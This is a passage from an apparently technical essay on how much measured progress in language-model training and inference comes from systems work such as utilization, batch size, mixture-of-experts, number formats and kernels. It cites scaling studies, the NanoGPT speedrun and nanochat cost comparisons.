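A larger batch gives each chip more arithmetic to do between exchanges, or lets more chips take part. P does not change and U rises. But the gradient from a batch is an estimate of the gradient over all possible text, and once that estimate is accurate, more examples add little.

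McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues described this trade-off in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). To reach a given loss with batch size B, a run needs

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

examples = E_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

S_min is the number of steps a run would need with an extremely large batch, and E_min is the number of examples it would need with a very small one. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min / S_min. At that size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. A rough estimate of B_crit is the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

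Training FLOP are proportional to examples, so relative to a very small batch

A = 1 / (1 + B / B_crit)

The eight-stage pipelines from the discussion of parallelism show how U and A pull against each other. Doubling the batch from 512 to 1,024 microbatches raises utilization by 5% on 64 chips and by 30% on 512 chips, because the larger cluster had much more idle time to fill. Whether this saves chip-hours depends on where the batch stood relative to the critical size:

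| Batch before doubling | Change in A | Net gain, 64 chips | Net gain, 512 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 of critical | × 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| 1/4 of critical | × 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| Critical | × 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Doubling the batch size from the critical size takes 50% more examples but 25% fewer steps. A developer in a hurry who has enough chips may accept the higher cost to finish training sooner.

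The critical batch size grows during training because the average gradient shrinks relative to the noise as the model improves. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted it as about 2 × 10⁸ tokens divided by the loss to the power 4.76. That gives 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 and 2.6 million at 2.5, so it doubles for every 13% fall in loss. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured it more directly and saw it rise rapidly early in training, then plateau. Developers can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them as training proceeds. Larger runs reach lower losses and can usually use larger batches, which partly offsets the difficulty of using more chips.

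### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many experts, which are separate blocks of parameters. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* has 512 experts per layer and uses 22 of them for each token. The model can store much more than an ordinary (dense) model that does the same arithmetic per token, so A rises.

U tends to fall because developers usually place the experts on different chips, so each token's intermediate results have to travel to its experts and back. Sani, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *FoMoE* that this happens in every forward and backward pass and requires the fast links of a single data center. Their own system trains across several sites and skips any expert that is not on the local site. That made processing up to 1.4 times as fast, and perplexity stayed about as good in their controlled tests. But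 skipping an expert changes the calculation, so a technique that looks like better parallelism also affects learning.

Researchers disagree about how much A increases. Gundlach and colleagues assume at most 2× at every scale, based on several comparisons. One with image models found slightly less than 2×, and another, at equal FLOP, found substantially less. A study that reported a larger gain did not hold FLOP equal. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts more than 7× at 10²² FLOP. In its law, the gain is a power of the model's sparsity, and the exponent rises with the logarithm of compute, so the gain grows with compute even if the design stays the same. Forethought cites a study that estimated 20× at only 10²⁰ FLOP.

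Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different mixture-of-experts designs with dense models. The 7× figure applies to a design with many small experts that activates 3.1% of its parameters, while older designs had fewer, larger experts. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) attributes another difference in results to the data. In 2022, researchers who kept the dataset fixed saw the benefit of routing diminish as models grew. In 2024, researchers varied the amount of data and the size of the experts, and found that mixture-of-experts models could consistently beat dense ones.

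Forethought uses the larger estimates to dispute the constant 2×. The objection is stronger for current models than for the period that Gundlach and colleagues cover, which ends in 2023, before researchers had worked out how to scale many small experts. The gain could have been 2× then and 7× now. But the 7× is a prediction for one favorable design, and the 20× estimate at a hundredth of the compute is hard to reconcile with it.

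Theory does not settle whether using mixture-of-experts shifts the scaling curve or changes its slope. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same exponents as for dense models when it counts only active parameters. The overhead of choosing among experts changes the constants, so in this analysis adding experts can shift the curve without changing its slope.

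The net gain also depends on U, which can be compared for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek trained 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Meta trained 405 billion on 15.6 trillion. At six FLOP per parameter per token, Meta's run took 11.5 times as many FLOP. It also took 11 times as many chip-hours, so the two runs achieved similar useful speed per chip, about 33% of the H100's 16-bit peak for DeepSeek and 35% for Meta.

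DeepSeek's engineers seem to have avoided the expected drop in utilization, but they did much of the arithmetic in eight bits, which raised the usable peak. Their utilization would be about half as high if measured against an eight-bit peak. The run therefore changed A, U and P together.

### The Transformer's two advantages

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM per FLOP grows with training compute. Its advantage per chip-hour should be larger still, because a Transformer processes all positions of a training passage at once. An LSTM carries a summary of the text forward from token to token, so it can't finish one position until it has finished the previous one.

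In the roofline model, an A100 must perform at least 208 FLOP per byte read from memory to reach its peak speed. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in two FLOP per token, so a matrix product performs roughly one FLOP per byte for each token that shares a reading of the weights. The chip therefore needs at least 208 tokens per reading. A Transformer processes all the tokens in a passage together, so one passage of 1,024 tokens is more than enough. An LSTM can process only one token from each passage at a time, so every chip needs 208 passages, or about 213,000 tokens. If each chip reads the full set of weights, a critical batch of 2.6 million tokens would keep only about 12 chips busy.

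This estimate is too pessimistic. About half of an LSTM's matrix work depends only on a layer's inputs, so hardware can compute it for many positions at once, and engineers can keep a small weight matrix in fast memory. But the rest of the work must still run one position after another, even with more chips.

The Transformer therefore raised both A and U but left P unchanged. Its advantage in U grows with the number of chips, so researchers would need to compare training times at several cluster sizes to estimate the combined gain.

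The speed and learning advantages can also occur separately. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* combines attention with Mamba layers. These layers pass information along the text as an LSTM does, but they use a simpler update that chips can compute for many positions in parallel.

### Long passages and missing baselines

For a passage of 131,072 tokens, standard attention stores 34 GB of scores per head in 16-bit numbers, so an 80 GB chip can't hold the scores for three heads. FlashAttention can run on the same chip because it never stores the full set of scores.

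On that chip, the old program has no running time to compare with. Gundlach and colleagues note that their own measure, compute-equivalent gain, may similarly be undefined if an older algorithm stops improving before it reaches the target, because no amount of compute is then enough. For long passages, whether this problem arises depends on the baseline. An engineer could divide the scores among many chips or calculate them in pieces, and that slower program, which nobody wants to use, would give a finite ratio. The size of the gain would then depend mostly on how much effort someone had put into the slower program.

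Other methods save memory by changing attention. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* has 64 query heads but two sets of keys and values, so each attention layer stores about 1 GB of keys and values for a million-token passage instead of 33 GB. Latent attention, which DeepSeek uses, compresses the keys and values into a short list of numbers and reconstructs them when needed.

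These variants move less data, which tends to raise U, mainly when a finished model generates text. P stays the same. Unlike FlashAttention, they restrict what the model can represent, so A could fall at a given passage length. If the saved memory allows longer passages, the model can learn from connections that a short passage cuts off, and A could rise. The net effect on A depends more on passage length than on compute. NVIDIA trained on very long passages only in a brief phase at the end, so effects at a million tokens did not apply to most of that run's chip-hours.

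### Where the premise holds

Systems gains leave learning unchanged, apart from rounding, when software changes only the order or location of the work. Examples include exact attention kernels, better overlap of communication with arithmetic, and pipeline schedules that compute the same gradients. Learning is nearly unchanged with eight-bit training under a good recipe and with batches far below the critical size. In those cases, a developer can measure tokens per second and treat the effect on learning as a small correction, though in a very large run even a loss difference of a few tenths of a percent is worth checking.

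Four-bit training, batches near the critical size, mixture-of-experts models and new architectures change both speed and learning, so neither effect means much alone. The relevant measure is the chip-hours needed to reach a fixed loss, with each method tuned separately and tested at several model and cluster sizes. Published studies rarely report this. Scaling studies usually count FLOP and leave out the time chips spend waiting, while systems papers report tokens per second and often compare loss at only one size.

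If a modeler treats four-bit training as a constant doubling of speed, and the rounding error persists as Kim and colleagues expect, the modeler will overstate the gain most for the largest runs. For those runs, four-bit training could even be a net loss despite the doubled speed.

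## Upper limits and the effect of new hardware

Systems gains can be the same size at every scale and still reach an upper limit, or be lost when the developer replaces its chips. The Jones equation leaves out both possibilities.

### The ceiling argument

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, groups faster kernels, better parallelism and narrower number formats as "optimizations" and argues that they can't produce sustained exponential growth. Each optimization brings a particular training setup closer to the best its hardware allows. A chip can't exceed 100% of its peak, and a number can't take up less than one bit, so a 10× improvement in two years won't turn into 100× in four and 1,000× in six.

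He does expect large one-time gains. He guesses that engineers could gain perhaps 20× over an early, careless implementation while keeping the hardware and training setup fixed. Many months later, after they had made the easy improvements, perhaps 3× would still be available. He illustrates these later gains with a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model quickly, where installing a newer version of the PyTorch software library made training 9% faster.

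These numbers are guesses by Byrnes, who writes that he is "not remotely an expert" and has no experience of training language models. The ceiling doesn't depend on them. A 20-fold gain from utilization alone would require a first version that used at most 5% of the chip's peak, or 2% if the tuned version reaches 40%. If a narrower format such as four-bit arithmetic supplies a factor of 4, utilization has to supply only a factor of 5.

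### How much room is left

A run at 40% utilization can gain at most a factor of 2.5. If learning efficiency A grows by a factor g each year, it needs

years = ln 2.5 / ln g

to deliver the same gain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of g for pretraining. Ho and colleagues put it at 3, while Gundlach and colleagues put it at 1.5 for small runs and 2.5 at the frontier. The table also gives a more realistic ceiling of 80%, roughly what well-written kernels for large matrix products reach on an H100.

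| Ceiling on U | Gain left from 40% | Equivalent at 3× a year | At 2.5× | At 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5× | 10 months | 12 months | 27 months |
| 80% | 2.0× | 8 months | 9 months | 21 months |

The total remaining gain from utilization is therefore worth between eight months and a little over two years of progress in learning efficiency. The upper limit is the same for every run, so runs with lower utilization have more to gain. In the pessimistic case that Salpekar and colleagues describe, failures would reduce the average utilization of a 100,000-chip run to 20%. The remaining gain would then be 5×, or 18 months of progress at 3× a year.

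An invented example shows how a ceiling on U affects the growth of software efficiency, S = A × U. Each year, A grows by 1.5× and engineers close half of the remaining gap between U and its ceiling of 80%.

| Year | U | Growth in U | Growth in S | Share of log growth due to U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | | | |
| 1 | 60% | 1.50× | 2.25× | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 1.17× | 1.75× | 28% |
| 3 | 75% | 1.07× | 1.61× | 15% |
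| 4 | 77.5% | 1.03× | 1.55× | 7% |

Extrapolating the first-year growth of S would give a 26-fold gain after four years, compared with 9.8-fold in the example. These numbers depend on the path of U, but as long as U has a ceiling, its contribution to growth must fade, and S eventually grows no faster than A.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same idea to AI systems that speed up their own development. In their model, overall efficiency depends on two components, only one of which AI helps researchers improve. Progress can accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating, which they call a growth spurt. One cause is a low ceiling, and their example is a kernel at 50% efficiency, which can at most double. Another is that the improved component comes to need few resources while the other needs as many as before, as in Amdahl's law.

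Their formula for adding the costs of two components can also describe the kernel. Let the useful arithmetic take one unit of time at peak speed, and let waste take w units more. The kernel's efficiency is then

e = 1 / (1 + w)

At 50% efficiency, the waste, w, is 1. Halving the waste raises efficiency to 67%, halving it again gives 80%, and a third halving gives 89%. Each step cuts the waste by the same proportion, but the speedups shrink from 1.33× to 1.20× to 1.11×. At efficiency e, cutting the waste by 1% speeds up the kernel by (1 − e)%.

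Now let θ be the percentage by which research on waste speeds up when overall efficiency rises by 1%, because more efficient training yields more capable AI researchers. With β again measuring how quickly ideas get harder to find, the condition for acceleration becomes

θ × (1 − e) > β + e

At β = 1, θ must exceed 3 when the kernel is at 50% and 9 when it is at 80%. With θ = 4, progress would therefore accelerate at first but stop accelerating once the kernel passed 60%, even if the AI researchers remained just as capable. Cunningham and colleagues add that even a temporary acceleration would be notable. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as in optimizing inference.

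### Tuning that expires

The discussion so far has assumed fixed hardware, but developers keep buying new chips, adopting new number formats and building larger clusters, and each change undoes some of the earlier tuning. Byrnes compares the work to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the runners must run as fast as they can to stay in the same place. From outside, a company's utilization looks the same as it did last year, although its models are bigger.

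A commenter on his post compiled published utilization figures for large training runs and systems:

| Run or system | Year | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (Nvidia) | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 2024 | 16,000 H100 | 38–43% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | 32,000 H100 | 39% of 16-bit peak |

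The commenter drafted the list largely with an AI model, but *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) gives the same 41% for the Llama 3.1 run. The list compares expert teams with one another, not with a careless first version, so it doesn't support the commenter's conclusion that systems work has gained about 2× rather than 20×. The figures do fit the Red Queen account, because utilization stayed within a factor of two over six years while engineers went from one chip to 32,000 and through several generations of hardware.

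Patel and Nishball also report benchmarks that trained a model of GPT-3's size on 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software. Between January and December 2024, utilization in 16-bit arithmetic rose from 34% to 54%, because Nvidia's engineers wrote better fused kernels and communication routines that took up fewer of the chip's processing units. The model, the batch and the chips stayed the same, so this is one of the cleanest published measurements of a systems gain. On a logarithmic scale, the gain covered 43% of the distance from 34% to full utilization. In a separate benchmark of an 8-billion-parameter model, speed improved only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025. The models differ, but we would expect gains to slow as utilization approaches its ceiling.

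By August 2025 buyers were installing the next generation, the GB200, but according to Patel and Nishball nobody had yet completed a large training run on it. The software was still maturing and the hardware was unreliable. A GB200 cost about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, so it had to be at least 1.6 times as fast to justify the cost.

A new number format also lowers utilization, as it did in Hu's four-bit run. In December 2024, utilization on the GPT-3-sized benchmark reached only 39.5% in eight-bit arithmetic, although each chip processed about 1.5 times as many tokens as in 16-bit.

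How much earlier optimization work carries over to new hardware depends on the kind of work. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes an attempt to run DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose developers had tuned it for Nvidia chips, on Huawei's Ascend 910. DeepSeek's attention code consisted of many small operations, and on the Ascend each had its own start-up delay. The Ascend also works best with matrices in a special block layout, so converting stored data used memory bandwidth. DeepSeek had overlapped communication with computation by reserving some of the Nvidia chip's processing units for data transfer, which made little sense on a chip with separate transfer engines.

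Huawei's engineers fused the small operations, stored the data in the chip's own layout and moved the transfers to those engines. Their system then processed prompts 18% faster per unit of peak speed than SGLang, an open-source serving program, did on H100s. They kept DeepSeek's ideas, such as compressing the keys and values and computing one half-batch while the other waits for data, but had to redo the implementation. Similarly, FlashAttention's tiling has stayed in use across several chips, while Dao and others rewrote the code for each one.

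In the Jones model, all knowledge lasts the way tiling has. A modeler could represent the part that doesn't last with a depreciation term:

U̇ = R^λ × U^(1−β) − δ × U

where δ is the fraction of utilization that changes in hardware and cluster size destroy each year. With constant research effort R, utilization settles at the level where the two terms cancel. If λ and β are both 1, that level is R/δ, so a team whose hardware changes twice as fast needs twice the effort to hold the same utilization. If the hardware stops changing, δ falls to zero and the same team can push U up toward its ceiling. Flat utilization therefore says little about how fast U would rise on chips that stayed the same.

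### A peak that moves

One reply to the ceiling argument is that utilization is a percentage of a peak, which hardware and software designers can raise together. NVIDIA reports that DeepSeek-V3 trained at 1,648 trillion FLOP per second per chip on 256 GB300s, compared with 606 trillion in earlier results on the GB200. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records*, a news report of the company's claims, adds that the GB300's speed rose from 1,088 trillion in November 2025 to 1,648 trillion by June 2026.

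On those numbers, the 2.7-fold improvement is a factor of 1.8 between the GB200 results and the first GB300 result, multiplied by a factor of 1.5 from later work on the GB300. The later factor works out to about 2× a year, as fast as some estimates of progress in learning efficiency. These are NVIDIA's figures for its own products, and part of the gain may come from lower-precision arithmetic, since NVIDIA also says its four-bit format speeds up training on the same Blackwell chips.

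If every new chip creates room for software improvements and engineers use most of it within a year or two, a series of temporary gains could look like steady exponential growth. The ceiling argument doesn't exclude this. But over several generations the growth appears in P, the peak speed, while U ends each cycle roughly where it began, and the series stops without new chips. It is also hard to divide the credit between hardware and software because, as another commenter on Byrnes's post points out, a new chip's special features provide no benefit until someone writes software that uses them. A forecaster who already multiplies by hardware growth therefore risks counting the same gain again as software.

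Gains from narrower number formats won't continue indefinitely either. If speed doubles each time the number of bits halves, going from 16 bits to one would increase speed 16×, and four-bit training already provides a factor of 4 of that, with some increase in loss.

### Inference and the memory limit

Inference seems to offer much more room for improvement, because a chip generating text often runs at a few percent of its peak. The model processes the whole prompt at once in the prefill phase, then generates the answer one token at a time in the decode phase.

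Each decode step reads the model's weights from slow memory and uses them for only one new token per user. As with the LSTM, the chip does about one FLOP per byte for each user it serves at the same time. The H100 variant in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* needs 214 FLOP per byte to reach its peak, so it can't exceed 0.5% of peak with one user or 4% with eight. For Alibaba's Qwen3 model, *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per FLOP as prefill.

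The Hopper study measured four models. In prefill, the large matrix products kept the chip's arithmetic at 92% of peak on average. In decode, with one to eight users, the average was 7.9%. The decode figure overstates the useful work because the H100's matrix instructions always process 64 rows, and with a single user 63 of them contain only zeros. For one matrix product in Llama 3 8B, the study puts useful speed at 0.11% of peak.

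During decode, the slow memory was already delivering 64% of its maximum bandwidth, so a better kernel for the same batch could gain at most about 1.6×. The study therefore rejects the 900-fold speedup that a utilization of 0.11% seems to allow. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) fitted a model of inference speed to six measured cases and got a bandwidth efficiency of 43%, which would leave room for a 2.3× speedup. Measured against memory bandwidth, which limits decode, kernel work has no more room for improvement than it does in training.

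The share can be even lower in some settings. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested several chips serving one user at a time, and the H100 achieved the lowest share of its peak bandwidth. The much cheaper L4 generated the same text at a lower cost per token.

Larger batches help far more, because all the users share each reading of the weights. The CloudMatrix384 report gives throughput for DeepSeek-R1 on several large deployments, and utilization follows from the model's 37 billion active parameters, or 74 billion FLOP per token:

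| Deployment | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own figures, H800 | 15% | 7% |
| SGLang, H100 | 24% | 8% |
| Huawei, Ascend 910 | 28% | 10% |

These figures are shares of the chips' peak eight-bit throughput. They leave out attention, and counting it could raise the decode figures considerably at the roughly 4,000-token context used here. Even so, decode utilization in some of the best-tuned systems of 2025 was well below that of a typical training run.

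The time users will wait for each token limits the batch size. With 96 users per chip, Huawei's system generated 1,943 tokens per second per chip, and each user waited 49 milliseconds per token. To bring the wait below 15 milliseconds, the engineers had to cut the batch to eight users, and throughput fell to 538 tokens per second.

The number of chips also matters. According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), a single eight-chip server running DeepSeek-R1 serves about 16 users at an acceptable speed and generates about 270 tokens per second, or 34 per chip. A 96-chip cluster that spreads the experts over all its chips generates 2,787 per chip, and the cost of a million tokens falls from $21 to $0.26. These are separate deployments, so other differences may contribute, but an 80-fold gap is much more than kernels could explain. It is an extreme case of a systems gain that depends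 on scale, since a developer with one server and 16 users gets none of it.

Other methods reduce the bytes that each token requires. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, without changing the distribution of its answers (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026). If the draft model proposes one extra token and the large model accepts it 70% of the time, the rate Huawei assumed, one reading of the weights yields 1.7 tokens on average. Redesigning the model can save more. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 stores 67 times less data per token of context than GPT-3, which leaves memory for larger batches. However, the developer has to choose this design before training.

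Chip design can also change the utilization percentage without any change in software. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) compares the H100 with the H20, which has far less arithmetic power relative to its memory bandwidth. The H20 reaches its peak at an eighth as many FLOP per byte, so the same memory-bound program could have eight times the utilization on the H20. If the two chips had equal bandwidth, the program would generate text no faster. For decode, tokens per chip-hour is therefore a better measure of progress than U.

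### Operations the chip can skip

The ceiling on U also applies only to a fixed list of operations. Software that skips unnecessary operations can save time by reducing F, the number of FLOP, and the ceiling on U doesn't limit that saving.

Chat services do this routinely. When a user sends a follow-up message, the server can keep the keys and values from the earlier conversation and process only the new text. In the tests in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, when a prompt of 2,048 tokens was repeated, the chip reprocessed at most the last 16 tokens, which is 1/128 of the original work. This avoided nearly all of the work, but utilization in the matrix products fell from 92% of peak to an average of 23% over all the repeated prompts, because so little text was left to process together. An engineer who counted the FLOP for the full prompt could calculate a utilization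 above 100%.

This reply is much stronger for inference than for training. A training run changes the weights after every step, so results stored from earlier steps go out of date. It can still skip some work without changing the result, such as the half of attention that causal masking discards. In Hu's run, where attention made up 22% of the counted FLOP, that saves 11% of the operations and makes training at most 1.12 times as fast. Larger savings come from changing the computation, for instance by letting each token attend to only part of the passage. Developers can keep making such changes after U has reached its ceiling, but they have to measure the loss as well as the speed, because the changes may alter what the model learns.

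## How much measured progress comes from systems work

Researchers have measured software progress in FLOP, in hours on fixed hardware and in dollars. Doubling a run's utilization halves the hours and the dollars but leaves the FLOP count unchanged. Dollar figures also change for reasons unrelated to software, such as cheaper chips.

### Operations, hours and dollars

Ho and colleagues produced the best-known historical estimate by fitting a scaling law to published test results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In this law, each year multiplies a model's effective parameters and effective data by constant factors. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of 2.8× a year (1.8× to 5.3×). Because the estimate measures compute in FLOP, systems gains can affect it only indirectly, for example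 when a faster kernel makes it practical to train on longer passages and those passages lower the loss.

The time it takes to train a model to a set target on fixed hardware reflects systems gains in full. But tracking progress this way requires keeping the hardware and target the same for years, which companies training frontier models have no reason to do.

Price-based estimates track the price of reaching a given level of performance. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes one from *Price of Progress* (2025), another paper by Gundlach and colleagues. *Price of Progress* used only open models, which any company can host, so that competition would keep profit margins from distorting the prices. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, it estimated progress at about 3× a year. The figure is close to Ho's, but it concerns the price of running finished models,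 not of training them. Byrnes thinks distillation, the training of small models on the output of larger ones, explains most of it. A faster serving kernel or a larger batch would also lower the prices, and the estimate doesn't separate these causes.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The cleanest public record of training time is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that Jordan maintains in *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024). Contestants train a small language model on eight H100s until its loss on a fixed set of web text reaches 3.28, and the fastest time wins. They may change the model, optimizer, batch size and kernels, but not the stream of training text. Each new record needs enough repeated runs to show that it reaches the target on average rather than by luck.

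The starting point was AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), which took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens. For a model with 12 layers, a width of 768 and passages of 1,024 tokens, the usual formula gives 857 million FLOP per token, or 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total. The run used six H100-hours, which could supply 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at peak, so this first entry ran at about 40% utilization. Better utilization alone could therefore speed up 16-bit training by at most a factor of 2.5.

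Holding the hardware constant matters here. Willison (2024) reports that Karpathy's program took 90 minutes on eight A100s. If the contest had let people change chips, switching to faster ones would have doubled the speed without any improvement to the program.

Jordan's log describes the first 20 improvements, up to January 2025, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 2.93. Sorting them by their descriptions gives three groups:

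| Kind of change | Records | Examples | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 2 | Spreading the optimizer's extra work over the chips; a newer PyTorch | 1.27× |
| Learning | 10 | The Muon optimizer; new connections between layers; tuned learning rates | 4.1× |
| Mixed | 8 | Lower precision; a new attention pattern with a kernel to run it; smaller batches | 3.0× |
| All | 20 | | 15.3× |

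Some placements are debatable. Shortening the attention window early in training counts as learning here because it removes arithmetic. The mixed group is large because contestants often submit several changes at once. One record combined a new activation function and better initial weights with padding of the embedding table, which mainly helps the chip run efficiently. Counting every mixed record as systems work would bring the systems total to 3.8×.

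The token counts suggest that it was much less. By early 2025 a run needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a factor of 13.7, so faster token processing accounts for only about 1.12× of the speedup. That leaves little room for a large hidden systems gain, although it isn't an exact measure of utilization because the work per token also changed.

Two systems records together gave a 1.27× speedup, but the chips ended up only 12% faster, partly because changes to the learning algorithm slowed them down. Muon, which rescales each update so that a few directions don't dominate it, needs extra matrix products at every step. One of the systems records spread those products over the eight chips and cut the time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes, but some of that gain was recovered speed that had been lost by using Muon. Engineers also have to recover lost speed when a cluster grows.

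METR (2026) counts 77 records in the contest by March 2026, with the time down to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a total speedup of 31×. Wang (2026) reports that in June 2026 an automated research system from the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, which would bring the total speedup to 35×.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by Hans Gundlach, examines how much of the contest's speedup up to 2026 came from using fewer FLOP. He had two AI systems estimate the tokens and FLOP used for each record, and found that other changes contributed only about 1.1×. The gap between FLOP and time was larger on the contest's other track, which uses a model of about 350 million parameters, though he still considers FLOP a good proxy there.

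Contributors attribute more of the progress to engineering when they look at individual changes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes with a rough estimate of the seconds each one saved. The ten labeled as machine learning saved 19 seconds, and the six labeled as engineering saved 9, including 3 from FlashAttention-3, the largest engineering gain. A 20% cut in time is a 1.25× speedup, and engineering's share, about a third, amounts to about 1.07×. That is consistent with a total of 1.1× over two years only if other changes kept undoing some of the speedup.

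### What one small machine leaves out

The speedrun provides little evidence about the systems work that large developers need most. All eight chips are in one machine, so there are no network delays between machines, and chips rarely fail during a run of a minute or two. Methods that keep a cluster of 100,000 chips running efficiently would not improve speedrun times, so the measured share of progress from systems work will be small, however valuable those methods are elsewhere.

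Short runs also obscure a dependence on scale that comes from fixed setup time. After the 21st record, Jordan banned a compiler setting that made the three-minute timed run about 3 seconds (1.7%) faster but took around 25 minutes of untimed preparation. If the saving stays at 1.7%, the setting saves time overall only in runs longer than about 25 hours. In a three-month run, the preparation time would be negligible.

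The 31× speedup in under two years came mostly from existing ideas. METR attributes 6.7× of it to ideas that contestants imported from papers or libraries, 3.0× to ideas they adapted, and 1.6× to ideas they invented. The mixed record with the new attention pattern cut the time by 30%, mostly because a contestant moved the program to a newly released PyTorch feature. The log contains only successful attempts, so it doesn't show how much effort went into failed ones.

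Jordan also tried the methods of October 2024 on a larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters. It matched GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, for $233 instead of $576, a gain of 2.5×. The same methods had cut the small model's time to between 12 and 13 minutes, a gain of 3.4 to 3.8×. The comparison is inexact because the larger model's target was a test score and the small model's was a loss, but Jordan agrees that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. Gundlach also finds slightly larger gains in smaller models.

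### From GPT-2 to nanochat

A longer comparison comes from nanochat, Karpathy's program for training a small chatbot from scratch. nanochat's *Leaderboard* ranks entries by how long eight H100s take to beat the largest GPT-2 model on CORE, an average over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says OpenAI trained that GPT-2 model in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000. nanochat now beats its score in 3.04 hours for about $73. The cost has fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year.

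Those prices let us partly split the cost reduction by source. Chip-hours fell from 5,376 to 24, a factor of 221, and the price of a chip-hour fell from $8 to $3. Newer chips also do more arithmetic per hour. Gundlach gives 420 trillion FLOP per second for the TPU device that rented at $8, against 989 trillion for an H100 in 16-bit. Cheaper hours and faster chips together account for a factor of about 6.3 in the cost reduction, leaving a factor of 94 for everything else.

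Byrnes had guessed almost the same hardware share:

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Optimizations | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |
| Product | 600× |

He offers this as a plausibility check and says he did not scrutinize it. The hardware factor is credible. Only the product of the other three is known, and data gets the largest share because nanochat trains on selected educational text, while GPT-2 used pages linked from Reddit. The target is also a set of knowledge tests, and such text should improve those scores more than it would improve next-token loss. The data factor is 1 in the speedrun, where the text is fixed.

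In a post, Gundlach independently estimates the systems factor for 2019 to 2024. Karpathy reproduced the largest GPT-2 in 2024 for $672. Gundlach starts from an original training cost of $43,000 to $50,000, divides by 10 for hardware and by 3 for the smaller number of FLOP, and attributes the remaining 2.25× reduction to better utilization and other non-FLOP gains.

The hardware factor looks too large because it uses 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for the H100. That is twice the 16-bit peak and applies to eight-bit arithmetic or to matrices with a special pattern of zeros, neither of which an ordinary 16-bit run uses. With 989 trillion, hardware accounts for 5.5× and the residual rises to about 4×. We can restate this residual as a difference in utilization. If OpenAI trained 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, its run took 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 11% of what its chips could have done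 in a week. By the same calculation, Karpathy's run took a third as many FLOP and had 43% utilization.

A rise in utilization from 11% to 43% is believable for a field that was just learning to train such models. But the gain is a residual, so it includes any error in the other factors. OpenAI never published how many passes GPT-2 made through its training text, and the figure of 100 billion tokens is based on an assumed ten. Twenty passes would double the early utilization and halve the gain. Gundlach warns that prices and passes could each be off by up to a factor of four, so Byrnes's 2.5× is well within the range.

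### The 700-fold figure

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the growth of A with a 700-fold fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss, although training time also depends on utilization. The similarity to nanochat's 600× is a coincidence, because that figure is a ratio of dollar costs and includes changes in hardware.

The 700 probably comes from an estimate that METR describes. Parker Whitfill, a co-author, estimated that training on fixed hardware had become 707 times faster since the original GPT-2, a figure that includes throughput gains from 16-bit numbers and FlashAttention. METR puts the growth in FLOP efficiency in his analysis at about 1.6 to 1.7× a year, which compounds to between 27× and 41× over seven years. The remaining factor of 17 to 26 must then come from running the operations faster.

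Measured by training compute, A therefore rose by a factor of perhaps 27 to 41, not 700. The error doesn't affect the paper's calibration of whether AI research can accelerate itself, because that calibration uses the growth rate of A from Ho and colleagues.

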